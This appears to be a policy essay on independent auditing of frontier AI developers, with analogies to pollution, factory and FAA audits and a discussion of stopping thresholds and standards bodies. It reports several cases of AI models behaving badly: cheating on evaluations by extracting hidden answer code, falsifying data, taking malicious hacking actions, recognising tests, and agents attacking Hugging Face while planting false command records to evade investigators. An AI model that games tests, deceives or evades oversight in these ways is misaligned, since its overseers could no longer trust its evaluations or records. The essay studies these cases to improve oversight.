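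In one Gujarat experiment, assigning auditors at random helped by stopping plants from choosing lenient ones. Random inspections were a drawback in the other experiment because they did not use what the regulator knew about which plants were dirty. An AI auditor would have few companies to choose from but would have to decide which models, test machines and logs to examine. A law that fixed those choices in advance could keep the auditor from looking where it suspected trouble.

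### Who pays for a factory audit

Clothing and electronics brands pay private auditors, or have their suppliers pay them, to check working conditions at the suppliers' factories. These audits sometimes fail badly. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected labour standard, and within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

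*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

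Nobody assigned payers or auditors at random here, so some of the difference may come from the factories. For example, a supplier confident of passing might be more willing to pay. But the result for payment matches the one from Gujarat, even though this study covered a different industry and dozens of countries.

The finding about returning auditors raises a concern about embedding evaluators in AI companies. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to recheck what they checked last time and may grow close to the managers they see regularly. An embedded evaluator sees the same managers every day. But a new evaluator could easily spend months learning how an AI developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in financial auditing, where they think assignments of more than one year may be better. One compromise would be to embed evaluators for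 two or three years and have a new team recheck a sample of their work.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

An aircraft maker in the United States cannot sell a new model to airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work, and in 2005 it reorganized the arrangement and gave the companies more authority. Some Boeing employees therefore checked Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. They knew the aircraft well and could examine a design long before a government inspector saw it.

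The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to tell it about important problems that they had raised inside Boeing. Business Jet Traveler reported that in some instances an employee raised a concern in 2016 but did not pass it on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. The report also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on in a simulator,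 while federal guidelines assume four. Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA about the test.

Republican leaders on the committee objected to the report, according to Fortune (2020). But the Transportation Department's inspector general, who investigates the department from within, reached a similar conclusion in 2021, finding that the arrangement did not ensure that these employees were "adequately independent" of Boeing (Fierce Sensors, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations (*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*).

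The FAA had known about the conflict of interest for years. By 2015 it had 13 open enforcement investigations against Boeing, which showed that employees who should have represented the FAA were representing the company. In a settlement, Boeing paid $12 million, risked another $24 million if it broke the terms, and agreed that the two people in charge of the delegated work would not advocate for the company. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the previous five years, or about $12 million every six and a half hours.

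These employees had excellent access but did poorly on most of the other six questions. Boeing selected them, paid them, could dismiss them and would probably be their next employer. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each new appointment, which changed the answer to only one of the questions.

An embedded AI evaluator would have similar access, so it matters who employs them. An evaluator employed by the developer would be in nearly the same position as the Boeing employees. One employed by an outside body, with a duty to report serious concerns to it, would not need the developer's approval to keep their job. The duty needs to be explicit, because the Boeing employees who spoke up did so to the wrong people.

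### AI evaluators who want to be let back in

Most AI evaluators today sign contracts with the developers they examine and depend on them to different degrees. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, recalled evaluators telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This account is secondhand, and she did not say how many evaluators had told her this or what they had left out of their reports. But it describes the incentive accurately, because there are few leading developers and an evaluator that loses access to one loses much of what it was set up to study.

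An auditor can depend on a developer financially without charging it a fee. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but that it has accepted free access to models and free credits for the computing needed to run them. A long series of tests on a new model can be expensive, so if a developer stopped giving credits, METR would have to spend its own money or run fewer tests. This gives the developer less influence than paying a salary would, and a grant large enough to cover the computing would remove it.

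Nondisclosure agreements can stop an evaluator from reporting what it learns, or even that it has a client. In January 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, revealed that OpenAI had paid for its difficult mathematics test, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing this until about the time OpenAI announced an impressive score on the test. Epoch later said that it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose it. In August 2025 METR warned in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had needed to approve the text.

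Such a review can legitimately keep trade secrets out of a report, along with details that would help somebody misuse a model. A report can also be unflattering even when the developer has a right to review it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack in 2026 contained plenty that must have embarrassed OpenAI. But the victim had already made the attack public by then, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. A fault that only the developer and the evaluator know about is a harder case.

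Developers also decide when testing starts, and can release a model before testing has finished. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its new models, when they had once had months. An evaluator with five days can run the tests it already has, but has little time to follow up a surprising result, so it could miss problems even if the developer hides nothing. A law could set a minimum testing period before release.

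Staff move between developers and evaluators in both directions. METR's founder came from a developer, and in 2025 Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic, one of the developers whose models the institute had arranged to test. Nothing suggests she had favoured the company, but outsiders can't tell whether the hope of such a job has made an evaluator more lenient. Requiring evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a developer would reduce the temptation, but would also put off some good applicants.

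In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They asked developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff.

These requests mostly concern access and publication. With editorial control, METR would not have needed approval for its GPT-5 report. Admitting several groups would make a finding harder to suppress, because a second group might discover the same thing. But each group would still need the developer's invitation, and disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove the conflict.

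The letter's requests would do more to make evaluators independent if developers didn't pay them directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool for evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The pool resembles the central fund in the Gujarat experiment, but a developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator. Copying the experiment fully would also require someone other than the developer to assign the evaluator, and another team to repeat some of the tests.

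Random assignment would also be harder in AI. The researchers in Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the first year and 34 in the second. Only a handful of groups can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and some specialize in one kind of risk. Picking at random between two qualified groups would still stop a developer from choosing its auditor, but staff at both might have former colleagues at the company. Until there are more evaluators, a public agency might do better to choose the group with the right skills and the fewest ties.

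### Whether enforcement power protects an auditor or makes it worth corrupting

Supporters of enforcement power can argue that it would solve the problem Bauer-Kahan described. An auditor with a legal right of entry, backed by a penalty for refusal, would not need the developer's permission to return. A developer also couldn't dismiss an auditor whose certificate it needed by law. Developers would have to take the auditor's findings seriously, which might help the auditor recruit people who would otherwise want to work somewhere with more influence.

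Requiring assessments by law has drawbacks even if nobody is corrupt. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that companies will test their models mainly for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both effects seem likely, since a requirement can force a reluctant company to do some testing but can also give a company willing to do more an excuse to do only what the law requires.

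The more serious objection is that enforcement powers give developers more reason to corrupt an auditor. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer about $170 million on the cautious estimate. Suppose an auditor can only advise, and an unfavorable report leads the board to delay a release by a month one time in twenty. Suppressing the report is then worth $8.5 million to the developer on average. If the auditor can block the release, and an unfavorable report delays it nine times in ten, suppressing the report is worth $153 million, 18 times as much. A developer could offer the auditor's staff better jobs or lobby for a friendlier person to run the auditing body.

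The safeguards would have to be stronger when more money is at stake. In Gujarat, auditors' pay for accuracy varied by up to 17,500 rupees, or about $350, per audit. That was apparently enough to matter when an audit cost less than $1,000, but no realistic bonus could compete with $153 million. An AI auditor would need protections that don't depend on matching the developer's money, such as rechecks by people the developer can't identify in advance and a ban on later working for the developer.

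The FAA shows that legal power and public funding are not enough to make an auditor independent. It could refuse to certify the 737 MAX and could ground it, and its staff were public employees. Yet FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, according to the House committee findings reported in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In an internal survey, 56% of the staff who certify aircraft said that outside influence on the agency was too great and was affecting safety. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that, even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

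But the FAA's power was useful once the agency was willing to act. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than the Chinese and European authorities, and kept it out of service for about 20 months. An adviser with the same evidence could only have asked the airlines to stop flying it.

The evidence from Gujarat partly supports both sides. The regulator's power to cut off a plant's electricity probably made a false audit more valuable, and when plants chose and paid their auditors, false audits were cheap and common. Under the new system the regulator had the same power, but plants could no longer choose an auditor who would give them a good report, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. If a legislature let an AI auditor block a release but left the developer to hire and pay that auditor, it would recreate the old system with much more money at stake.

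## What an auditor can establish, and how sure it must be to stop a model

Even an honest auditor can be wrong, and some findings are much harder to get right than others.

In a compliance finding, the auditor determines whether a developer followed its own written rules. Suppose a company's framework requires a safety committee to read the results of a bioweapons test before every release. To check this, the auditor needs the framework, the dated test results, the committee's minutes and interviews with a few people who attended. Whether the committee met before the release is a question of fact, so the auditor's main difficulty is making sure that the records are complete and that the model the committee read about is the one customers received.

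An adequacy finding is a judgment of whether those rules would keep the risk low enough if everyone followed them. A 2026 Fortune article supporting the FRONTIER Act describes making this judgment as the job of the verifiers the bill would license. The auditor needs an account of how a disaster could happen, evidence that each safeguard would interrupt it, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can supply the account and the evidence, but the acceptable level of risk is a political choice. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September). Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same framework without either making a mistake.

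A danger finding is a forecast of whether a particular model is likely to cause serious harm, whereas a compliance finding is mostly about the past. The auditor needs to know what the model can do at its best, what it tends to do when nobody asks for anything harmful, how well its safeguards hold up and who will use it. A dangerous ability alone isn't enough to conclude that a model is dangerous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability, and OpenAI released it in September with stronger safeguards.

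An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. An auditor might approve a company's main chatbot without seeing an internal research model with wider permissions. It might test a model the week before an engineer relaxes a filter, or check the public service but overlook the servers that hold the model's parameters. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may behave differently once somebody connects it to tools and leaves it running for days.

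### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. A high level does not mean that a company's safeguards are good, since an auditor could be very confident that they are poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
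| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
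| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any model, system or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

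The dates come from January 2026, and all but the first depend on somebody investing in better methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate models and would gain from more auditing, but they are fairly frank about how little the lower levels can detect.

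Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 aim to catch deliberate deception. An auditor at AAL-1 can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, as well as glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2 it can also detect sloppiness and selective reporting of favourable test results. Neither level would reliably reveal a training run that the company had hidden. An audit possible today could therefore justify penalizing a careless developer, but a clean report is only weak evidence that a developer has been honest.

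### The limits of current tests

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

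- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the runs with cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

If a law suspended every model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under the usual scoring rule but illegal under the other two, and a judge would have to choose which rule to apply.

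METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgement was reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the scores and had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on its non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but also that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It is easier for an adviser to rely on this kind of judgement than for an authority whose order a company will challenge in court.

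Models can also recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The scores depend somewhat on the questions the researchers asked and on which model produced the real-use transcripts. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can spot a test, not whether they then behave differently.

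A model that acts on its awareness of being tested could distort the result in either direction. It might hide an ability or behave unusually well, or it might behave badly because it assumes that nothing in a simulation matters. Both problems came up in the testing of GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research had three days with the model. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. OpenAI reports that Apollo concluded the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

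The UK AI Security Institute tested the model Astra in simulated hacking challenges. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to get harmful code into an open-source project, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the Institute could not tell how much this affected the model's behavior.

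*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. That may have been too cautious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. OpenAI also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on about 54,000 simulated coding tasks. After it dropped the cases where either model showed signs of knowing it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Dropping those cases doesn't fully solve the problem, however, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

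Some models also respond differently depending on who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognize the user as a particular AI researcher. One of the researchers told Krywko that the effects were small on average. An auditor could avoid this problem by testing under an ordinary customer's name. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, would go further and sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect scrutiny. That evidence would be more realistic, but it would mostly reveal problems that had already started.

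### What investigators established after the Hugging Face attack

Outside investigators did much better when they studied an incident that had already happened. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, a copy of the agents' message board, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. To check for gaps, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. They estimated that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

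They also found out how agents that should have been isolated had made contact. The agents all installed software through a shared package store that did not keep its users apart, and they left messages for one another there. Many had impossible tasks, because the target software could not be broken into in the required way, and these agents looked for ways to cheat.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the scope, excluded its planned fixes, and could redact non-public information. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack, and provided a fuller set only for the third visit. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of commands, planted by the agents themselves. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in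 the attack. They found no case of the model lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

These limits could easily affect a count of messages, but they hardly weaken the finding that the isolation had failed. On this evidence alone, an authority could have ordered OpenAI to give each agent a separate package store. In June, METR's estimates of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do had differed by a factor of more than 20.

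A real incident is also better evidence of danger than a bad test result. Anthropic writes on its alignment research blog that the weight of an alarming test transcript depends on whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. Neither question arises after an attack on a real company, but by then somebody has already been harmed.

### How often a flagged model is dangerous

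To stop a model before it does harm, an authority usually has to rely on tests. Suppose 2% of new models are above some danger threshold, and a test flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 models, 20 are above the threshold, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 below the threshold. The probability that a flagged model is above the threshold is therefore 18/(18 + 49), or about 27%.

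The answer depends heavily on the invented 2% figure. If 20% of models were over the line, a flag would be right about 82% of the time. Nobody knows the true rate, because there have been few frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe that could confirm a test result.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. A model that fails both has about an 87% chance of being over the threshold, but if it fails the first and passes the second, that chance falls to about 4%. The second test helps much less if both share a weakness, such as a scoring program that the model can fool.

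Test awareness mainly makes a pass less reassuring. With the original figures, a model that passes one test has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognize the test and behave well, that chance rises to about 1.2%, and the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls from 27% to about 16%.

### The stopping threshold

How sure an authority should be before it stops a model depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a model is over the line, C the loss from stopping a model that is not, and L the loss from releasing one that is. Stopping the model has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, and releasing it has an expected loss of pL. Stopping therefore has the smaller expected loss when p is greater than C/(C + L).

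Take the earlier example of a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, and suppose a stop costs it all its revenue for 45 days. C is then about $6.2 billion. If the harm would be $1 billion, the authority should be at least 86% sure before it stops the model. If the harm would be $100 billion, 6% is enough. After one failed test the probability is 27%, so the authority should leave the model on sale in the first case and stop it in the second. A second test could change either decision. Failing it would raise the probability to 87%, which is enough to stop the model in the first case, and passing it would lower the probability to 4%, which is too low to justify a stop in the second.

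Losing all revenue is an extreme assumption, since a developer that can't release a new model can usually keep selling the old one. A 45-day delay costs about $0.25 billion on the earlier cautious estimate of what a new model adds to profit. The threshold for a $1 billion harm then falls from 86% to 20%. But revenue can understate the cost of a delay, because customers often value a service at more than they pay for it.

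The formula also makes assumptions about the harm:

- L is an average over all the models above the line. If only one in ten of them would lead to a $100 billion disaster, L is $10 billion and the threshold rises from 6% to 38%.
- Stopping a dangerous model costs nothing. If its lost revenue counts as a loss too, the threshold becomes C/L, and at $6.2 billion no degree of certainty would justify a stop to prevent a $1 billion harm.
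- The stop prevents the harm entirely. If the developer can't find the fault within 45 days, or a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, the stop prevents less and L should be smaller.

Deaths are harder to include. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. At $10 million each, 50 deaths, roughly where California's definition of catastrophic risk begins, count as $0.5 billion. An authority would then have to be about 92% sure if C is $6.2 billion, or 33% sure if C is $0.25 billion. A single failed test would be enough only if the death toll would exceed roughly 1,700 at the higher C, or 70 at the lower. Someone who thinks it wrong to weigh strangers' lives against a company's sales would use a higher value per death. The same value should also apply to patients who might die because a useful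 model was unavailable.

For the largest harms, the formula can justify stopping models that almost certainly could not cause them. A million deaths would count as $10 trillion, so with the higher cost the threshold is about 0.06%. Presumably far fewer than 2% of models could cause such a disaster. If one in 10,000 could, a model that failed the test would have about a 0.18% chance of being one of them. That is above the threshold, so the authority should stop the model, but about 555 of every 556 models it stopped would be incapable of causing the disaster. An authority with that record would probably soon lose its powers, even if every decision was correct on the evidence.

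### Which findings could support a fine, an order or a suspension

Compliance findings can support a fine. The evidence is mostly records and interviews, a court can review it, and the authority can repay the money if the finding is wrong. An audit at AAL-2 should be enough in most cases. AAL-1 is enough for plain breaches, such as a missing report.

An adequacy finding could support an order to correct a specific gap, if there is a published standard to judge it against. The auditor needs much less certainty than it would to stop a model, because many corrections are cheap. If separating the package stores costs $1 million and might prevent a $1 billion harm, the order is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.1% chance of preventing that harm. A general finding that a company's framework is weak would be a poor basis for an order, because the company could not tell how to comply.

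A suspension requires a finding that the model is dangerous, and one flagged test is too little evidence unless the possible harm is very large. A working demonstration is much stronger evidence. If examiners watch a model break into a well-defended test system and confirm that it did not cheat, a false alarm is unlikely. In the earlier example, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the probability that a flagged model is over the threshold from 27% to about 95%. A real incident can be equally convincing. With weaker evidence, an authority could hold a new model back for a week or two while a second team tests it, which costs much less than holding it back for 45 days.

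If a developer refuses access, the auditor has no finding. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. A suspension for refusing access does not require an estimate of danger, and the developer can end it by letting the auditor in.

Inconclusive tests are harder to deal with, because the developer may have cooperated fully. Blocking every model with an inconclusive result would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR did not consider a significant advance, but letting all such models through would favour developers whose models cheat the most. The least bad option is probably a short delay with a fixed end date, during which the developer pays for better tests.

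## Private auditors, standards bodies and public agencies as holders of the power

A legislature could give enforcement power over developers to private auditors, a public agency or a standards body, which writes the technical rules used to judge products or practices. Most plans involve more than one of these and differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have the best-known plan for private auditors with real power. They outlined it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which they have since updated. It has five steps:

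1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private firms devise ways of achieving those outcomes and apply for licences to act as regulators.
3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator sets requirements for its clients and can fine those that break them.
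5. The government measures the outcomes, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that doesn't achieve them.

To reduce the risk of biological weapons, for example, the government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts would license only companies whose methods give high confidence that a skilled attacker can't get a model to help terrorists make a toxin. The panel would make this licensing standard more precise as it learned.

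Hadfield and Clark argue that a market for oversight is needed because nobody yet knows how to write detailed safety rules for AI. Under Canada's rules for soft toys, by contrast, a toy fails if its fabric catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No comparable test exists for whether a model is "robust" or under human oversight. Developers are working on such tests, but they answer to their own managers. If the law made developers buy oversight, independent firms would have a reason to invest in better tests.

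### Fathom's opt-in version

Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a weaker version of this plan. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* says that the government would still set the outcomes and license independent verification organizations (IVOs), but developers would choose whether to take part. Those that did would get partial protection from lawsuits. An IVO could not fine a developer. Its only real penalty would be to withdraw the developer's certificate, which would also end the fees the developer pays it.

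Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer will join only if certification is worth more to it than meeting the standards costs. Suppose a developer expects to pay $60 million a year in claims and certification would halve that, saving it $30 million. In the earlier cautious example, delaying a new model by a month cost about $170 million, so a week's delay would cost about $40 million. The developer would therefore stay out if the standards delayed one release a year by a week. Lawmakers could offer more protection from claims in return for stricter standards, but the people harmed would then recover less.

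Supporters can answer that a voluntary scheme is easier to pass and that developers can leave if the auditors turn out to be incompetent. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, write that private governance can do things the government cannot, but can't replace what only government can do.

States have so far been cautious about the liability protection. Fathom backed California's SB 813, but the version the governor signed in September only lets a court consider an audit. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five IVOs whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

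### Would auditors compete on leniency?

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks auditors in such a market would offer the minimum the government allows, as quickly and cheaply as possible. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate bundles of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to a more lenient one. The government had approved the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival.

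Customers may not correct this. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire code because their own building might burn. But Scholl points out that some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly audited model, because much of the risk falls on other people.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality, because each would have to achieve the government's outcomes to keep its licence. The government would need to license enough of them to be able to close one, and might limit each one's market share. The shortage of large audit firms after Arthur Andersen's collapse illustrates the risk of relying on too few.

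This answer works well when failures are frequent. If cars overseen by one regulator injure 130 people for every 100 injured by cars under a rival regulator, the government will soon notice. It works less well for catastrophes, because they are rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a disaster among its clients to 0.1% a year, and a lenient one lets it rise to 1%. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record (0.999^10), but the lenient one still has a 90% chance (0.99^10). The government probably couldn't tell them apart before a disaster happened.

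The government would therefore have to judge the private regulators' methods, as Hadfield and Clark's panel on biological weapons would. Hadfield and Clark accept that this requires technical expertise in government. But a government with enough expertise to tell a good test from a bad one has already solved much of the problem that the private market was supposed to solve.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. He may be too pessimistic, because auditors assigned at random in Gujarat could still earn more by being accurate. An AI authority could similarly pay a bonus for each serious fault that a second team confirms, which would reward better methods without letting the developer choose its auditor. The bonus would work less well for faults that neither team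 knows how to find.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standards body usually cannot fine or stop anyone. Its rules gain force when insurers, inspectors or courts rely on them. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-testing organization, is the classic case. Fire insurers sent William Merrill, an electrical inspector, to the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where electric lighting was a new and poorly understood fire risk. The next year, with insurers' support, he set up the laboratory that became UL.

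Insurers paid for fires, so they had a reason to favour equipment that had passed UL's tests. Cities and states then adopted the National Electrical Code, a private document first published in 1897, and their inspectors commonly looked for a laboratory's mark when deciding whether to accept equipment. Federal workplace rules now require many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a recognized laboratory, and UL is one of several. A manufacturer can still make an untested lamp but will have trouble selling it to a large shop or getting it past a building inspector.

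Manufacturers choose and pay UL, yet its mark has stayed valuable for more than a century, probably in part because fires are common enough to expose a bad standard. UL also has thousands of clients, so it depends little on any one of them, and its inspectors make unannounced visits to factories. An auditor of frontier AI would have perhaps half a dozen large clients, and there might be no disasters to expose a bad standard. Even UL could be fooled. In 1980, the owner of Federal Pacific Electric, which had sold millions of circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had obtained UL approvals by deceptive means.

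The EU gives standards force more directly. Its AI Act lets the European Commission ask private European standards organizations to write "harmonized standards", which turn the act's general requirements into technical ones. A company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must treat it as complying with the matching part of the act unless there is evidence that it does not. A company may use another method but must then show that the method meets the law. Most companies will follow the standard because that is easier, so it can become almost compulsory in practice.

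The process has been slow. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and Hadfield and Clark give 2026 as the expected completion date. The EU has since postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed the delay in November 2025. For general-purpose models, the EU relies in the meantime on a voluntary code of practice from 2025, whose first signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

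### Who writes the standard

In theory, a standards body brings together more expertise than any single auditor or agency could hire. It also gives every company the same target. But the experts mostly work for the companies that will have to follow the standard. Large companies can pay employees to attend committee meetings for years, which few consumer groups can afford.

A 1980 vote on the National Electrical Code shows how companies can sway a standards body. The association that publishes the code was about to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in walls. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust law, but by then a maker of plastic conduit had spent years in court.

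Hadfield and Clark have a more basic objection than unfair voting. They think elected governments should decide what makes an AI system fair and how much risk is worth taking for a better model, because people disagree about these questions. Nobody much minded when the Franklin Institute, a private body in Philadelphia, developed safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836, because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode. Hadfield and Clark think adding more groups to standards committees would not fix the problem for AI.

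They also doubt that the standards contain much technical detail. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, tells a company to adopt a policy on responsible AI and set objectives, but lets the company decide what those objectives require. The public can't easily check such documents because many have to be bought. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that standards referenced in EU law must be free to read.

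Exact standards for AI are possible. A Chinese standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. This is easy to check, although a model could pass and still give dangerous answers to questions outside the set. Here the government decided what the model should refuse and left engineers to work out the test.

The weaknesses of standards bodies matter less for some frontier risks than for fairness. Hardly anyone wants a model to help make a biological weapon, so engineers could reasonably write the rules for testing whether it can. Deciding how much remaining risk to accept is still a political question.

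A self-regulatory organization would both set standards and enforce them. The usual model is FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects firms and can expel them, while the SEC reviews its rules and supervises it. Expulsion is a serious penalty because the law generally bars brokers from doing business with the public unless they belong to FINRA. The Cato Institute (2026) finds the analogy appealing, with technical organizations writing tests for AI models and accredited evaluators carrying them out. An AI equivalent would need a similar law, or a developer that disliked its rulings could leave.

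### The case for a public agency

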